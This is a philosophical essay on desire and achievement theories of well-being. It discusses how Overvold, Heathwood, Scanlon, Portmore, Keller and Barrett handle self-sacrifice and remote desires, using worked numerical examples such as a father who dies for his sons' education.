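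Brandt's treatment of the condition shows how easy this problem is to miss. In his 1982 paper, he agrees that a desire theory needs some such restriction, because otherwise it would imply that he benefited himself by choosing to die for a moral principle. He gives three examples of desires whose satisfaction does not obviously benefit the person: altruistic desires, the aversion to doing anything immoral, and the desire to be a morally ideal person. He declines to work out a restriction himself and refers readers to Overvold's suggestion, which he summarises as counting only states of affairs that entail that the person is alive. But being a morally ideal person entails being alive, and so does doing something immoral, so the suggestion deals with only the altruistic desires on Brandt's list.

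Brandt's own solution was to give up the desire theory for a happiness theory, mainly because he saw no plausible way to add up desires that change over time. On his account, which resembles the Preference-Hedonism that Parfit discusses, people's welfare is the amount of enjoyment in their lives. This makes self-sacrifice easy to explain, because the father gives up decades of enjoyment. Like other forms of hedonism, it also implies that the businessman loses nothing by being deceived.

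### The father's two lives

Other philosophers accepted Overvold's diagnosis. Thomas Carson wrote that the desire theory needs a restriction if a fully informed person is to be capable of self-sacrifice, and Brad Hooker cited the argument with approval. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, collects these and several other endorsements and argues that they are all mistaken. He notes that Hooker, a paragraph after endorsing the argument, alludes to something like Heathwood's own solution.

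Heathwood objects that Overvold's condition ignores desires about things like the success of one's children or one's most cherished projects, just as the Success Theory ignores the sports fan's desire for a win. He also thinks the condition isn't needed to make self-sacrifice possible. The theory Overvold criticizes ranks the lives open to a person by which one the person now prefers. A summative theory ranks them by the desires the person would have within each life, and someone may prefer the life with the lower total.

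Heathwood adds details to the father's case to show how. If the father lives, he cannot pay for his sons' college, and they have decent but less happy lives. He suffers periods of guilt but learns to overcome them, and his life is long and satisfying. He knows all this and has it vividly in mind when he decides to die.

Heathwood gives no figures, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose the father's desire for his sons to go to college has strength 50 and his desire to go on living has strength 20. These desires move him now, so he chooses to die. His total from then on is 50 − 20 = 30. If he lives, the frustrated desire about college subtracts 50, but suppose everything else he gets and fails to get over the following decades, including his survival, comes to 180. His total is then 130. He prefers to die, but living would be better for him by 100, so the theory can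 count his death as a sacrifice without excluding any of his desires.

Heathwood uses two examples to suggest that people can knowingly prefer a life in which they get less of what they want. The first is people who put off going to the dentist although they know they will regret it. Since that might be weakness of will, he also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice. She can have a life of decadence and come to want decadence, while everyone else is miserable. Or she can have a life of toil that she will hate, while everyone else flourishes, and she will no longer want them to. She knows that the first option would give her far more satisfied desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent.

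Heathwood has a separate reason for preferring the summative approach. People's attitudes to their lives as wholes change over time. A theory based on those attitudes might have to imply that the same life is good overall relative to one date and bad relative to another, which he thinks makes no sense. He mentions that Carson and Phillip Bricker have suggested averaging a person's attitudes over time. Such an average would not depend only on what the father wants on the day he decides, so it too could differ from his choice.

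This answers Overvold's claim that self-sacrifice is impossible on an unrestricted theory. A different worry arises if the father loves his sons more. If his desire about college has strength *c*, his total is *c* − 20 if he dies and 180 − *c* if he lives. These totals are equal when *c* is 100.

| Strength of the desire about college | Total if he dies | Total if he lives | Better for him |
|---|---|---|---|
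| 50 | 30 | 130 | living |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | neither |
| 120 | 100 | 60 | dying |

The more he wants his sons to go to college, the less he gives up by dying for them, and if the strength of that desire is above 100, he gives up nothing. Under Overvold's condition, the desire about college no longer counts, so the totals are −20 and 180 however strong it is, and his death is always a sacrifice.

The turning point also depends on how often the theory counts a lasting desire. In Heathwood's version, the father goes on wanting his sons to have gone to college for some time before he gets over it. If the theory subtracts the strength of that desire once a year for five years, the totals are equal when *c* is only about 33. Brandt had complained that such sums make the value of getting something depend on how long the person wanted it, even if they rarely thought about it.

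### Too little sacrifice?

Heathwood considers the charge that his theory still allows too little self-sacrifice. In his example, Alice badly wants to go to a disco with her friends on Friday night. With full and vivid knowledge of both options, she decides to help at a soup kitchen instead, because she thinks it is right. Her choice will not affect the rest of her life. Since she freely goes to the soup kitchen and stays there, she must want to be there more than at the disco. It seems to follow that she gets more of what she wants by staying, and so sacrifices nothing.

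Heathwood denies that this follows. The value of the evening at the disco depends on the desires Alice would have had there, whereas the argument relies on the desires she has at the soup kitchen. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with strength 10 and wants to be at the disco with strength 6, for a total of 10 − 6 = 4. At the disco, her desire to be there might have risen to 9 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen fallen to 3. She would also have wanted to be dancing with her partner and hearing the song that was playing, which might have added 7. Her total would have been 9 + 7 − 3 = 13, so she made a sacrifice by going to the soup kitchen.

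To revive the objection, a critic has to stipulate that Alice would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen and forming few new desires. Heathwood thinks that in that case it is no longer intuitive that she does what is worse for her, though her act can still be admirable and praiseworthy. He thinks the father's case is different, because the intuition there is so clear that a desire theorist could not plausibly reject it.

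This is a good reply about Alice, but it doesn't help when the father's desire has strength 120. If he stays alive, his life is as long as before, and all his other desires in it turn out as they did before. Heathwood might say that the frustration of such a strong desire would torment the father, which would make death less obviously worse. But on this theory a desire can be frustrated without the person feeling it, and we can suppose that the father has overcome his guilt and seldom thinks about the college. It still seems better for him to live. So the unrestricted theory has to reject an intuition that Heathwood says it cannot plausibly reject.

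Part of the problem is the timing of the benefit. The sons start college four years after their father's death, when he no longer wants anything. If a satisfied desire benefits people only while they still have the desire, his total if he dies is −20 however strong the desire was, and living is better for him until *c* reaches 200. A limit on when desires count would therefore keep many cases of self-sacrifice possible without limiting what the desires are about. It would help less in cases where the person survives the sacrifice and sees the result.

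### Acting on the weaker desire

Mariqueo-Russell accepts Heathwood's summative theory and agrees that it handles the father's case. The theory also handles a case of Darwall's in which nobody dies. Sheila has a degenerative disease that will leave her with severe memory loss and no idea where her money has gone. A fairly cheap medicine would cure her, but she prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a city destroyed by war. Her loss comes later, when the disease frustrates the desires she has then.

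But Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, thinks Heathwood has left something out. Imagine giving up a sunny day in the park for the important but dull work of handing out leaflets about air pollution. Even before any later frustration, it feels as though you are acting against your stronger desires. Heathwood can say, as he does about Alice, that you would have got more of what you wanted in the park. Yet he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that you most want to do what you are doing, so he cannot accept that you are acting against your stronger desires, as you feel you are.

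Mariqueo-Russell makes room for self-sacrifice by denying that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If your desire to hand out the leaflets has strength 4 and your desire to be in the park has strength 7, you may still hand out the leaflets. Your welfare score is then 4 − 7 = −3 instead of 7 − 4 = 3, and you have voluntarily and knowingly acted against your own interest. This rejects the first step of Overvold's argument, that if an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.

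He supports the idea with other cases in which the strength of a desire seems to differ from its power to motivate. People give in to temptation while feeling that they want something else more. They forget to pay off a credit card although they have never stopped wanting to avoid the fine. A severely depressed man had electroshock therapy in the hope of being well enough for his son's wedding, but on the day he could not get out of bed, and said that it broke his heart. Mariqueo-Russell thinks it would be perverse to insist that the man didn't really want to go.

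These examples are persuasive, but they require Mariqueo-Russell to treat the strength of a desire as a psychological fact that choices reveal imperfectly. Economists who derive strength from people's choices cannot say that someone freely and knowingly chose what they wanted less. If strength is a psychological fact, the feeling of sacrifice is some evidence of which desire was stronger, though a person can also feel reluctant because a task is boring and still want, overall, to do it.

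His proposal also helps little when someone makes a sacrifice wholeheartedly. He describes a parent who, when their children face terrible harm, is enthusiastic about sacrificing themselves for the children, and he regards this as self-sacrifice. Such a parent does not seem to be acting on the weaker desire. Heathwood's explanation may be enough if the parent has many good years to lose. But if the parent has few, or the desire is strong enough, the unrestricted theory implies that they have done what is best for themselves.

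Connie Rosati offers a way to accept that implication and still call the act a sacrifice. As Mariqueo-Russell reports her view, self-sacrifice is the loss of part of the self, such as one's life, a limb or a central project, and it need not make a person worse off. He replies with the example of a man who gives a kidney to a stranger, expecting nothing, and wakes to find that the stranger is a billionaire who rewards him with a large share of a fortune. The man has lost part of his body, but Mariqueo-Russell finds it odd to call the donation a sacrifice when it has left him so much better off. Appel (2021), in *Three Papers in Ethics*, also rejects the existing restrictions and offers another analysis of self-sacrifice that is meant to fit an unrestricted theory. But redefining the word does not resolve the father's case, because people who think he would have been better off alive are judging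 his well-being, which they can do without using the word "sacrifice".

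## Aims, projects and achievement

Overvold's condition excludes the father's desire to send his sons to college, although the father wanted nothing more. Griffin would count a desire like that. In a passage that Lukas quotes, Griffin compares his desire that the stranger on the train succeed with his desire that his own children prosper. Neither desire is about Griffin himself. But the stranger's success never becomes one of his aims, whereas his children's prosperity is one of his "central ends", and the success of his own life depends on achieving it.

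Other philosophers have developed similar views in more detail. They hold that people benefit from achieving their aims, and that a mere wish coming true does not benefit anyone in this way. Heathwood lists such aim-achievement theories alongside the desire theory, not as versions of it. Both kinds of theory make a person's good depend on their own attitudes, but having an aim takes more than wanting something.

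### What it takes to have an aim

Lukas shows that an aim is more than a strong desire. He intensely wants to keep his job and intensely wants the Earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days. Keeping his job is one of his central ends, but the Earth's orbit is not an end of his at all, because he does not hope to achieve anything concerning it. He thinks a promising view is that people's central ends are the things they intensely want to bring about and act to bring about. By this test, Ana's novel is a central end, but the sick man's recovery is not, and neither is a team's victory for the ordinary sports fan, who can only watch.

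In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) considers someone who wants a distant star to contain certain elements. If the star does contain them, that person's life does not seem to go any better. But it might if the person were an astronomer who had devoted a lifetime to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

The astronomer has no influence on the star but is trying to find a true theory, and the star's composition settles whether the attempt has succeeded. So the example shows that people can succeed or fail at something because of facts far outside their lives, not that hard work can make the chemistry of a star good for someone. Forrester's deranged physicist runs experiments to make the number of atoms in the universe prime. Even if the number is prime, he has no such success, because his experiments did nothing to make it so.

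### Scanlon's rational aims

Scanlon uses "aim" broadly, so someone can have the aim of being a good son without ever having decided to adopt it. Success can mean living up to a value, such as honesty, as well as producing a result.

Scanlon adds that the aim must be rational, meaning that nothing about it gives the person good reason to revise or abandon it. The man who counts blades of grass would therefore gain nothing from merely finishing a lawn, though he might enjoy the counting. The person must also actually have the aim. Nobody can pursue everything worth pursuing, and Scanlon thinks that selecting what to pursue is a central part of a rational creature's life. This gives people's choices a role that he thinks informed desires lack. Suppose you would badly want to learn French if you fully appreciated what speaking it would be like. French is worth learning because of the enjoyment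 and other benefits, and the desire you would have adds nothing to them.

Some successes contribute much more to well-being than others. On a seaside holiday, Scanlon might aim to swim every day or to show his child an unusual bird. These aims are rational, but he finds it implausible that his well-being is a sum of such successes. More comprehensive goals, such as succeeding in a career or being a good parent, give people their reasons for pursuing many smaller ones. A physicist looks for the right instrument in order to do an experiment, and does the experiment for the sake of a career in physics. Finding the instrument contributes to the physicist's well-being mainly by helping with that career. This view captures much of what attracted Parfit to a global theory, and it doesn't require people to have preferences about their lives as wholes.

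An aim can also matter after someone has given it up. Scanlon imagines a man who starts a political movement, promotes it for many years and then abandons it. Long afterwards, it greatly benefits society. If the man was wrong to think the movement not worth pursuing, Scanlon is inclined to say its success makes his life better. If he has since joined an opposing group, which group's success would benefit him more depends partly on how much time and effort he gave to each and how much he contributed.

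On this account, well-being includes enjoyment and friendship as well as success. Friendship requires caring about one's friends, but it is good for people in ways that go beyond succeeding at an aim. A misanthrope whom others adore may get useful help from them, but he doesn't get the good of friendship, because he doesn't care about them.

### Effort or sacrifice

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Simon Keller defended a less demanding view of which goals count. He thinks that achieving a goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is irrational or immoral. On his view, the man who counts blades of grass gains something by finishing his count.

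Keller is stricter about how the goal comes about. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, builds on his account with two conditions. To have a goal, a person must intend to bring it about through their own efforts, so they must believe they can affect it. Someone can want to have an immortal soul but can't have that as a goal. To achieve the goal, their efforts must help to bring it about. If someone starts a company to get rich, but it goes bankrupt and they inherit millions from an uncle instead, they haven't achieved their goal, because their efforts didn't help to make them rich.

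Keller also holds that an achievement is worth more to a person the more productive effort they put into it, meaning effort that helps to achieve the goal. Portmore objects that this gives people a reason to choose the option that takes more effort. Suppose you are choosing between reading all of Hemingway and all of Tolstoy, and the two are equally long, rewarding and challenging. But Hemingway's works come in more volumes and so require more trips to the library. On Keller's view, you would be better off choosing Hemingway. Similarly, you would be better off solving a set of very easy sums by hand than with a calculator, even if doing so had no other benefit. Keller accepts the general implication that, in this respect, your life goes best if you set goals that you will achieve and that take as much effort as possible.

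Portmore agrees that what people have invested in a goal affects how much its achievement is worth to them, but he measures investment by sacrifice. He describes two Olympic athletes who train equally hard. Fred loves training and would do it even with no hope of a medal. Greg dislikes it, misses his wife and children, and puts up with it only for the medal. Portmore thinks Greg has more to gain from winning. People can also sacrifice a great deal before making any effort. A teacher called Ed misses the birth of his first child because he has to report at once to train for a space shuttle flight. He already has a lot invested in completing the training, though he hasn't begun it.

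According to Portmore, success matters in these cases because it redeems the sacrifice. It is bad to have given something up, and worse to have given it up for nothing. Suppose that pursuing a goal lowers someone's well-being by 30 units. If they fail, they remain 30 units worse off. If they succeed, the success can make up for some or all of the loss, but redeeming a sacrifice never leaves a person better off than if they had not made it. So no one has an incentive to take the long way round to a goal just to redeem the extra sacrifice.

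A result can redeem a person's sacrifice even if it isn't the one they had in mind. Dave works a second job to pay for his daughter's education, but she dies just before starting college, and the money gives him and his wife a more comfortable retirement. Portmore supposes that Dave would also have been willing to make the sacrifice for that retirement, and concludes that the sacrifice was not in vain.

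### A vaccine programme

Suppose Leila spends ten years running a vaccine programme in a poor country. She turns down better-paid work at home, sees little of her parents and often dislikes the job. When she leaves, most children in the province are still unprotected. Six years later, the programme has reached nearly all of them and measles has disappeared from the province. Omar gave the programme a small sum in its first year because he wanted to help it succeed. Petra read about it in a newspaper and hoped it would work. None of the three ever learns the result.

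If all three wanted measles gone with strength 10, the unrestricted desire theory implies that the programme's success is worth 10 to each of them. Views about aims distinguish between them:

| | Leila | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin | benefits, because this was one of her central ends | no benefit | no benefit |
| Scanlon | benefits a good deal, because the programme shaped ten years of her life | very little | no benefit |
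| Keller | benefits in proportion to her productive effort | very little | no benefit |
| Portmore | benefits, partly by having her sacrifices redeemed | very little | no benefit |

The two views have different implications if we change the details. Suppose Omar gave his life savings, which took him five minutes. On Keller's view, the success is still worth very little to him, because he made hardly any effort. On Portmore's view, it is worth a lot to him, which seems closer to the truth. But suppose Leila loved every day of her ten years and would have chosen them even if the programme had no chance of success. Then she made no sacrifice for the success to redeem, yet it would be strange if it benefited her much less because she had enjoyed working for it. Portmore can say that it still benefits her, because achievements may also benefit people for other reasons, such as how difficult or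 valuable they are. But those reasons would have to explain the whole benefit in her case.

Suppose the programme collapses after Leila leaves, and a foundation she has never heard of gets rid of measles with its own vaccine. On Keller's and Portmore's definitions, this is a windfall and she has achieved nothing. Scanlon has an example that supports this verdict. Suppose one of his aims is to save Venice, and a wealthy benefactor wants to do something for him. He thinks it would be odd for the benefactor to save the city on his behalf, and would make more sense to contribute to his campaign. That suggests he benefits from the campaign's success, and not simply from Venice's survival. Still, Leila might reply that she went abroad to protect children and never minded who protected them.

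The disagreement about worthless goals is easier to separate from the problem of remote desires. Suppose Leila's only goal had been to get every child in the province to wear a lucky charm, and she had spent the ten years achieving it. Keller would say that she gains as much from this success as she would from an equally laborious vaccine programme, Scanlon would say that she gains nothing from it, and Portmore leaves the question open. Whether Keller or Scanlon is right, Petra still gains nothing from a wish she did nothing about.

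Portmore's account also affects whether someone should carry on with a project. Suppose Leila's ten years have left her worse off by 30. She could leave now, which would end the programme, or stay two more years and lose another 10, with an even chance of success. Assume that success would fully redeem her sacrifices and bring her no other benefit. Her total loss is 30 if she leaves. If she stays, it is equally likely to be 40 or nothing, an average of 20, so staying is better for her. Economists would usually say that the 30 is gone whatever she does and that staying only adds a loss of 10. In their view, someone who treats the 30 as a reason to continue commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Portmore replies that this is no fallacy if later success can make past sacrifices less bad. He sees it as an advantage of his account that it makes sense of people who finish a doctorate because they have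 already put so much into it.

### Why should effort make the difference?

Lukas doubts that turning a wish into an aim can help with remote desires. He imagines Parfit making the stranger's cure one of his central aims. Parfit offers encouraging words, hoping to lift the stranger's spirits and improve his chances. A few days later, while enrolling in medical school to learn how to help him, Parfit chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years later, the stranger is suicidally depressed and not taking his medicine. He remembers Parfit's words, feels happier, takes the medicine and recovers. Without that memory he would not have recovered.

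Parfit has now done what he set out to do. But he never learns of the recovery, and it doesn't affect what he does, thinks or feels. Lukas sees no reason why someone who thought the recovery irrelevant when Parfit merely wished for it should think otherwise now. He concludes that we should say the recovery benefits Parfit in both versions or in neither, and he prefers to say both.

Parfit's words work much as he meant them to, by improving the stranger's mood, so an achievement theorist can't easily dismiss the cure as luck. A better reply is that Parfit has invested very little. Saying a few kind words took almost no effort, and although medical school would have taken more, enrolling did nothing for the stranger. Both Keller and Portmore can therefore say that any benefit from his investment is tiny.

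In a case of Portmore's with far more at stake, Dr Smith neglects her family and gives up professional recognition to look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She works in secret because her research illegally uses fetal stem cells. She finds a cure but has a heart attack on her way to publish it. An opponent of abortion finds her and destroys her only records. She dies a few days later, and nobody is ever cured. Portmore regards this as a terrible misfortune for her, because she wanted to cure people and would not have made the sacrifices just to discover a cure that nobody would use. Even if we add that she never regained consciousness, we may still be inclined to agree that her life would have gone better if someone had published her results.

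Lukas could agree too, since she wanted a cure so badly. He grants that achieving central ends usually benefits people more than getting what they merely want. He thinks this is because people want their central ends more intensely and form many other desires while pursuing them. To test whether investment matters in itself, we need people who want something equally strongly but have invested different amounts. Portmore describes Abe and Bert, who want the same result equally badly. Abe reasonably believes his only chance is to press a button on his television remote once. Bert reasonably believes he must keep pressing one for at least an hour a day for a year. Both do what they think they must, and Portmore thinks Bert has more to gain from success.

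A desire theorist can explain this too. By the end of the year, Bert presumably wants not to have wasted it. If each man wants the result with strength 10, and Bert wants not to have wasted his year with strength 6, success is worth 10 to Abe and 16 to Bert. If we stipulate that Bert doesn't care whether he wasted the year, it is much less obvious that he has more at stake than Abe. So the unrestricted theory can explain why Leila gains more than Petra, but not why Petra should gain nothing, which is what the appeal to aims was meant to explain.

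An achievement theorist therefore needs to explain why an event should count for Leila but not for Petra when neither of them hears about it. One answer is that the event determines whether Leila's efforts had a point. Portmore compares this with a prediction of rain, which later weather makes true or false. Later events can likewise determine whether a sacrifice had a point, without any backward causation. Petra did nothing towards ending measles, so its end cannot give a point to any effort of hers.

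This need not mean that Leila is better off on the day measles disappears. Portmore draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that later events can't change how well someone was doing at an earlier time, but can change what that time contributes to the value of the whole life. In an example Portmore adapts from Velleman, Hal and Ian each have ten miserable years in a first marriage and ten happy years in a second. Hal's second marriage succeeds largely because of what he learned from the first, while Ian learned nothing useful from his. Portmore thinks Hal's life went better, although the two lives contain equal amounts of happiness and achievement.

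The example makes it plausible that the connections between events in a life can matter in themselves. But Hal lives through both marriages and knows what the first taught him. Someone could accept that his happy years redeemed his miserable ones and still deny that Leila benefits from events six years later, in another country, that she never hears about. This raises a version of Lukas's question. Her work affects the children's health, but why should their health affect how well her life goes?

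Scanlon's answer is probably the best one available. A rational creature lives by choosing ends and pursuing them, so how well it lives depends partly on whether the pursuit succeeds. If that is right, Leila's success is part of her life because she succeeded at something she was doing. Lukas can still say that trying well is all that matters on Leila's side, but Scanlon's answer gives a reason for treating her differently from Petra that does not depend on what either of them feels or learns.

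The answer is less attractive for people who can't act on their desires. Suppose a prisoner thinks of little but his sick daughter and knows he has no way to help her. Her recovery then can't be one of his goals in Keller's and Portmore's sense. If she recovers and he never finds out, they have to treat his case like Petra's. He might still have the broader aim of being a good father, but her recovery doesn't show whether he has achieved it. Griffin's own example has a similar difficulty, since parents have little control over whether their grown children prosper. Anyone who thinks that the avalanche was bad for Parfit's bereaved exile should doubt that effort is what matters.

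### Succeeding for other people

Counting altruistic aims brings back Overvold's problem. The father aimed to send his sons to college, and he succeeded by giving up his life. If success is worth more to people the more they have given up for it, his death begins to look good for him. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) defends the related view that it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly identify. He lists self-sacrifice and disinterested values among the objections to it.

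Portmore's limit implies that redemption alone can't make dying better for the father than living. Suppose the rest of his life would have been worth 100 to him. If he dies and the insurer refuses to pay, he loses that 100 for nothing. If his sons go to college, that may give back some or all of the 100, but never more.

It might make dying just as good, though. If the sons' success restored the whole 100, the father would be no worse off for having died, and it would be odd to say he had sacrificed his own good. Portmore defines self-sacrifice as knowingly choosing what is worse for oneself to make some end more likely. A fully redeemed sacrifice doesn't seem to meet this definition unless we measure the father's loss before counting the redemption. A simpler solution would be to hold that redemption is always partial. If success could restore at most half, the father would still lose at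 least 50.

The limit also applies only to redemption. Portmore allows that someone may combine his account with the view that achievements benefit people according to their difficulty or the value of the goal, and that these benefits may have no upper limit. Leila's programme protected a whole province. If she benefits in proportion to the value of that protection, her ten years may have been the best thing she could have done for herself, however miserable they were. The unrestricted desire theory faced the same problem when the father's desire was strong enough, though here the problem comes from the value of the goal rather than the strength of the desire.

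An achievement theorist has to say how much success matters relative to other goods. Dorsey's *First steps in an axiology of goals* treats this as the first problem for the view that success in goals and projects is the main element of welfare. Scanlon doubts that there is a general answer about how much weight to give enjoyment and success. But he thinks well-being includes more than enjoyment, so someone who gives up a cherished ambition to help their family may have a worse life as a result, even if it contains more joy and less stress than the life they gave up.

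Scanlon also thinks that people seldom need to work out how much they benefit from their own altruism. If he campaigns to save Venice, succeeding will make his life better, but he campaigns because Venice is worth saving. Adding up the benefits to himself would make his aims look self-interested when they are not. This answers Schwartz's charge of egoism, since someone can benefit from an act without doing it for the benefit. It leaves open whether the father lost more than he gained.

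The father may not have needed that calculation, but a friend trying to talk him out of his plan would. Scanlon accepts that a person's well-being matters more to friends and benefactors than to that person. But he thinks friends may have reason to help someone become a labour organizer when the career is worth pursuing but will leave that person worse off overall. He is assuming that people can end up worse off by devoting themselves to a worthwhile aim, though he gives no rule for when this happens.

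## Restricting by how a thing is wanted

Scanlon's campaigner wants to save Venice because the city is worth saving, and Overvold's father wants his sons to go to college because he loves them. Neither seems to want these things for his own sake. Some philosophers think this explains why people do not always benefit from getting what they want. On their view, a desire theorist should ask for whose sake someone wants a thing, rather than what the thing is or whether they have made it an aim. Heathwood proposes a different restriction, on which a desire counts only if its object genuinely appeals to the person. Both proposals imply that two people can want the same thing, in some sense equally strongly, even though only one of them would benefit from getting it.

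### Wanting something for someone

The first idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*. While examining Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire, he simplified the discussion by considering only what a man desires for its own sake, not as a means, and only what he desires "for himself---not benevolently for others". Sidgwick doesn't argue for the second limit or explain how to apply it. Read strictly, it seems to exclude any desire with a benevolent motive, and Heathwood objects that devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children do well. But a parent can want a child to recover both for the child's sake and for their own, and a less strict reading would ignore only the benevolent part of that desire.

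*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) examines what it is to want something for somebody. The object of a desire is usually a state of affairs, such as a person's doing well. Darwall thinks that when the desire comes from caring about the person, it also has an "indirect" object, which is the person. To show that the indirect object adds something, he borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that people who at first want money for what it buys can come, by association, to want it for itself. A desire for someone else's good could arise in the same way. An official whose pay has long depended on how well her clients do might go on wanting them to do well after the bonuses stop, without caring about them. If a client fell ill, she would be disappointed but not sad for the client.

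Darwall uses the idea of wanting something for someone's sake in a theory that competes with the desire theory. He holds that what is good for people is what one should want for them insofar as one cares about them. Barrett keeps the idea but drops the "should". On his theory, something is good for people to the extent that they actually want it intrinsically and for their own sake.

The difference matters for people who care little about themselves. Darwall describes a depressed man who stays at home although he knows he would enjoy an evening with his friends. He agrees that going out would be better for him but doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. On Darwall's theory, the evening can be good for him whatever he thinks of himself. Barrett can say that once the man was out and enjoying himself, he would want the enjoyment for his own sake. But that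 reply doesn't cover a case where he still wants to finish his degree, only for his parents' sake, and fails. Barrett's theory implies that the failure is not in itself bad for him, though most people who cared about him would think it was.

### The father and the award

Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what they desire and how strongly they desire it. Barrett thinks this leaves out the desire's target. He writes a desire as D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*), meaning that an agent *A* desires, with strength *s*, that *x* be the case, for the sake of a target *t*.

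Barrett's main example is a father whose daughter accuses him of wanting her award for his own sake. Whether or not she is right, he wants the same thing, and we can suppose he wants it equally strongly. Barrett concludes that the difference between the two cases must be in the target.

A desire can have more than one target. If you and a partner will share the credit for a project, you might want it to succeed entirely for your own sake, entirely for your partner's, or partly for each. Some desires seem to have no target. Someone who wants there to be beauty in the world need not want it for anyone's sake.

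The obvious objection is that the selfish and unselfish fathers want different things. Perhaps the selfish father wants to enjoy having a successful child, the unselfish one wants his daughter to enjoy her success, and each wants the award only as a means to that. Or the selfish father might want the award as a means to his own enjoyment, while the unselfish one wants it for itself. Either way, a fourth place would be unnecessary.

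Barrett accepts that this account may be plausible for the father but denies that it covers every case. Suppose a friend's child is in danger and you want the child to be safe, not as a means to anything else. You might want this for the child's sake, for your friend's sake or for nobody's in particular. All three desires are intrinsic and have the same object, so the distinction between means and ends can't explain how they differ.

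A critic might doubt that wanting the child to be safe for your friend's sake is ever intrinsic, since perhaps you only want to spare your friend grief. We can test this by supposing that your friend has lost touch with the child and will never hear what happened. If you still want the child to be safe for your friend's sake, you don't want it merely to prevent grief. I think many people would recognise such a wish. The critic could reply that you want your friend's life to go well and regard the child's safety as part of that. Barrett's argument about means doesn't rule this out, because a part is not a means. But the reply would explain targets by appeal to well-being, which is what a theory of well-being is supposed to explain.

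Barrett also considers explaining targets by adapting Overvold's condition. On this account, you want something for a person's sake if it could happen only while that person exists. This is clearly wrong, because a landlord who wants a tenant to honour a contract need not want it for the tenant's sake. Barrett knows of no better explanation and thinks that targets are a basic feature of desires. His theory does not require this, though, so he can adopt a good explanation if someone finds one.

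### Strangers, spouses and duties

Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so on Barrett's theory the recovery does not benefit Parfit, even if he hears about it and has never stopped wanting it. The same goes for someone who wants the war in Ukraine to end, if they want this for the sake of its victims or for nobody's sake in particular. Someone with a home near the front might also want it for their own sake, and then the end of the war would be good for them.

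Barrett thinks that people who love a child or a partner come to want that person's life to go well for their own sake as well as for that person's. On his account, the avalanche can therefore be bad for the exile in Parfit's example, a case the Success Theory had trouble with, even though the exile's desire was about the children. The prisoner who can do nothing for his sick daughter can also be better off if she recovers, which theories about aims had trouble explaining.

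The restriction also does better than Overvold's with the witness who testifies against her employer. She wants to do her duty, but not for her own sake, so doing it doesn't make up for the career she loses. But Barrett thinks it plausible that someone who wants to be morally upright for their own sake, as a kind of personal project, does benefit from succeeding.

As for Overvold's father, the most difficult version was the one in which his desire about college has strength 120. Before any restriction, his total was 100 if he died and 60 if he lived. On Barrett's theory, we need to know how much of that strength is for his own sake:

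| Strength for his sons' sake | Strength for his own sake | Total if he dies | Total if he lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | −20 | 180 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 70 |

Dying is better for the father only if he wants his sons to go to college largely for his own sake. In that case it is much less clear that he is sacrificing his own good for theirs. So the theory allows for self-sacrifice however much he loves his sons, which the unrestricted theory could not.

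The theory also has the less welcome implication that a parent can benefit less from her child's flourishing because her love is more selfless. Suppose two mothers have equally strong desires for their daughters to flourish, one entirely for her daughter's sake and the other half for her own. If both daughters flourish, only the second mother benefits directly. Barrett could reply that hardly any parent is like the first mother, since loving a child involves wanting things for one's own sake as well. That may be true, but it would be strange if the first mother had to become a little more selfish before her daughter's happiness could be good for her. On this theory, her only benefit would be any joy she felt, if she wanted that joy for her own sake.

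### A stranger cured for one's own sake

We can object to Barrett's theory by changing Parfit's case of the sick stranger. Suppose you meet the stranger and, for your own sake, want him to recover. Barrett's theory implies that his recovery makes you better off, but that claim may seem no more plausible here than in Parfit's case.

In the first part of his two-part reply, Barrett asks us to imagine how someone could come to have this desire. Parents sometimes beg a child who doesn't care about safety to wear a helmet for the parents' sake. We don't normally feel this way about people we have just met, but perhaps the stranger affected you greatly and you felt you had found a kindred spirit. With these details, Barrett no longer finds it counterintuitive that you benefit when the stranger recovers, just as you might if your spouse did.

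The second part of the reply is about someone who forms no such bond and, for no apparent reason, wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's own sake. Barrett has no decisive intuition about whether this person benefits. If we feel that they don't, he thinks this is because the desire is bizarre, like the desire to have exactly 92 friends. The case would then be part of the separate problem of worthless desires, and whatever solves that problem should deal with it.

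The first part is fairly persuasive, although the helmet is not an ideal example. A parent whose child is badly hurt will suffer, so the plea may really be to avoid that suffering. A better example would be someone who never learns what happened to the kindred spirit. We can be less confident that this person benefits, but Barrett doesn't have to say that they benefit, because he leaves open whether a desire theorist should also require awareness.

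The second part is weaker. Counting blades of grass seems pointless because of what the person wants, whereas a stranger's recovery is well worth wanting, and the only odd thing is that the person wants it for their own sake. Barrett could say that there is no reason to want it in that way. But someone fully informed about the stranger might still want it that way, so the usual appeal to informed desires might not exclude it. He would need a standard for when it makes sense to want something for your own sake, and the most natural one is that the thing would be good for you. A desire theorist cannot use that standard without assuming what the theory is meant to explain.

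### Is the theory circular?

Barrett expects readers to find his solution too easy, and he answers three charges. One is that he has invented targets to get rid of awkward cases. He replies that we need targets to describe the father and the shared project, whatever we think about well-being. That seems right. Darwall also had the idea of an indirect object in a book that rejects the desire theory.

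Another objection is that the theory is incomplete without an explanation of what it is to want something for one's own sake. Barrett compares a desire's target to its strength, which many philosophers accept as basic. If targets are also basic, the theory is missing nothing, and if they are not, the correct explanation of them will complete it.

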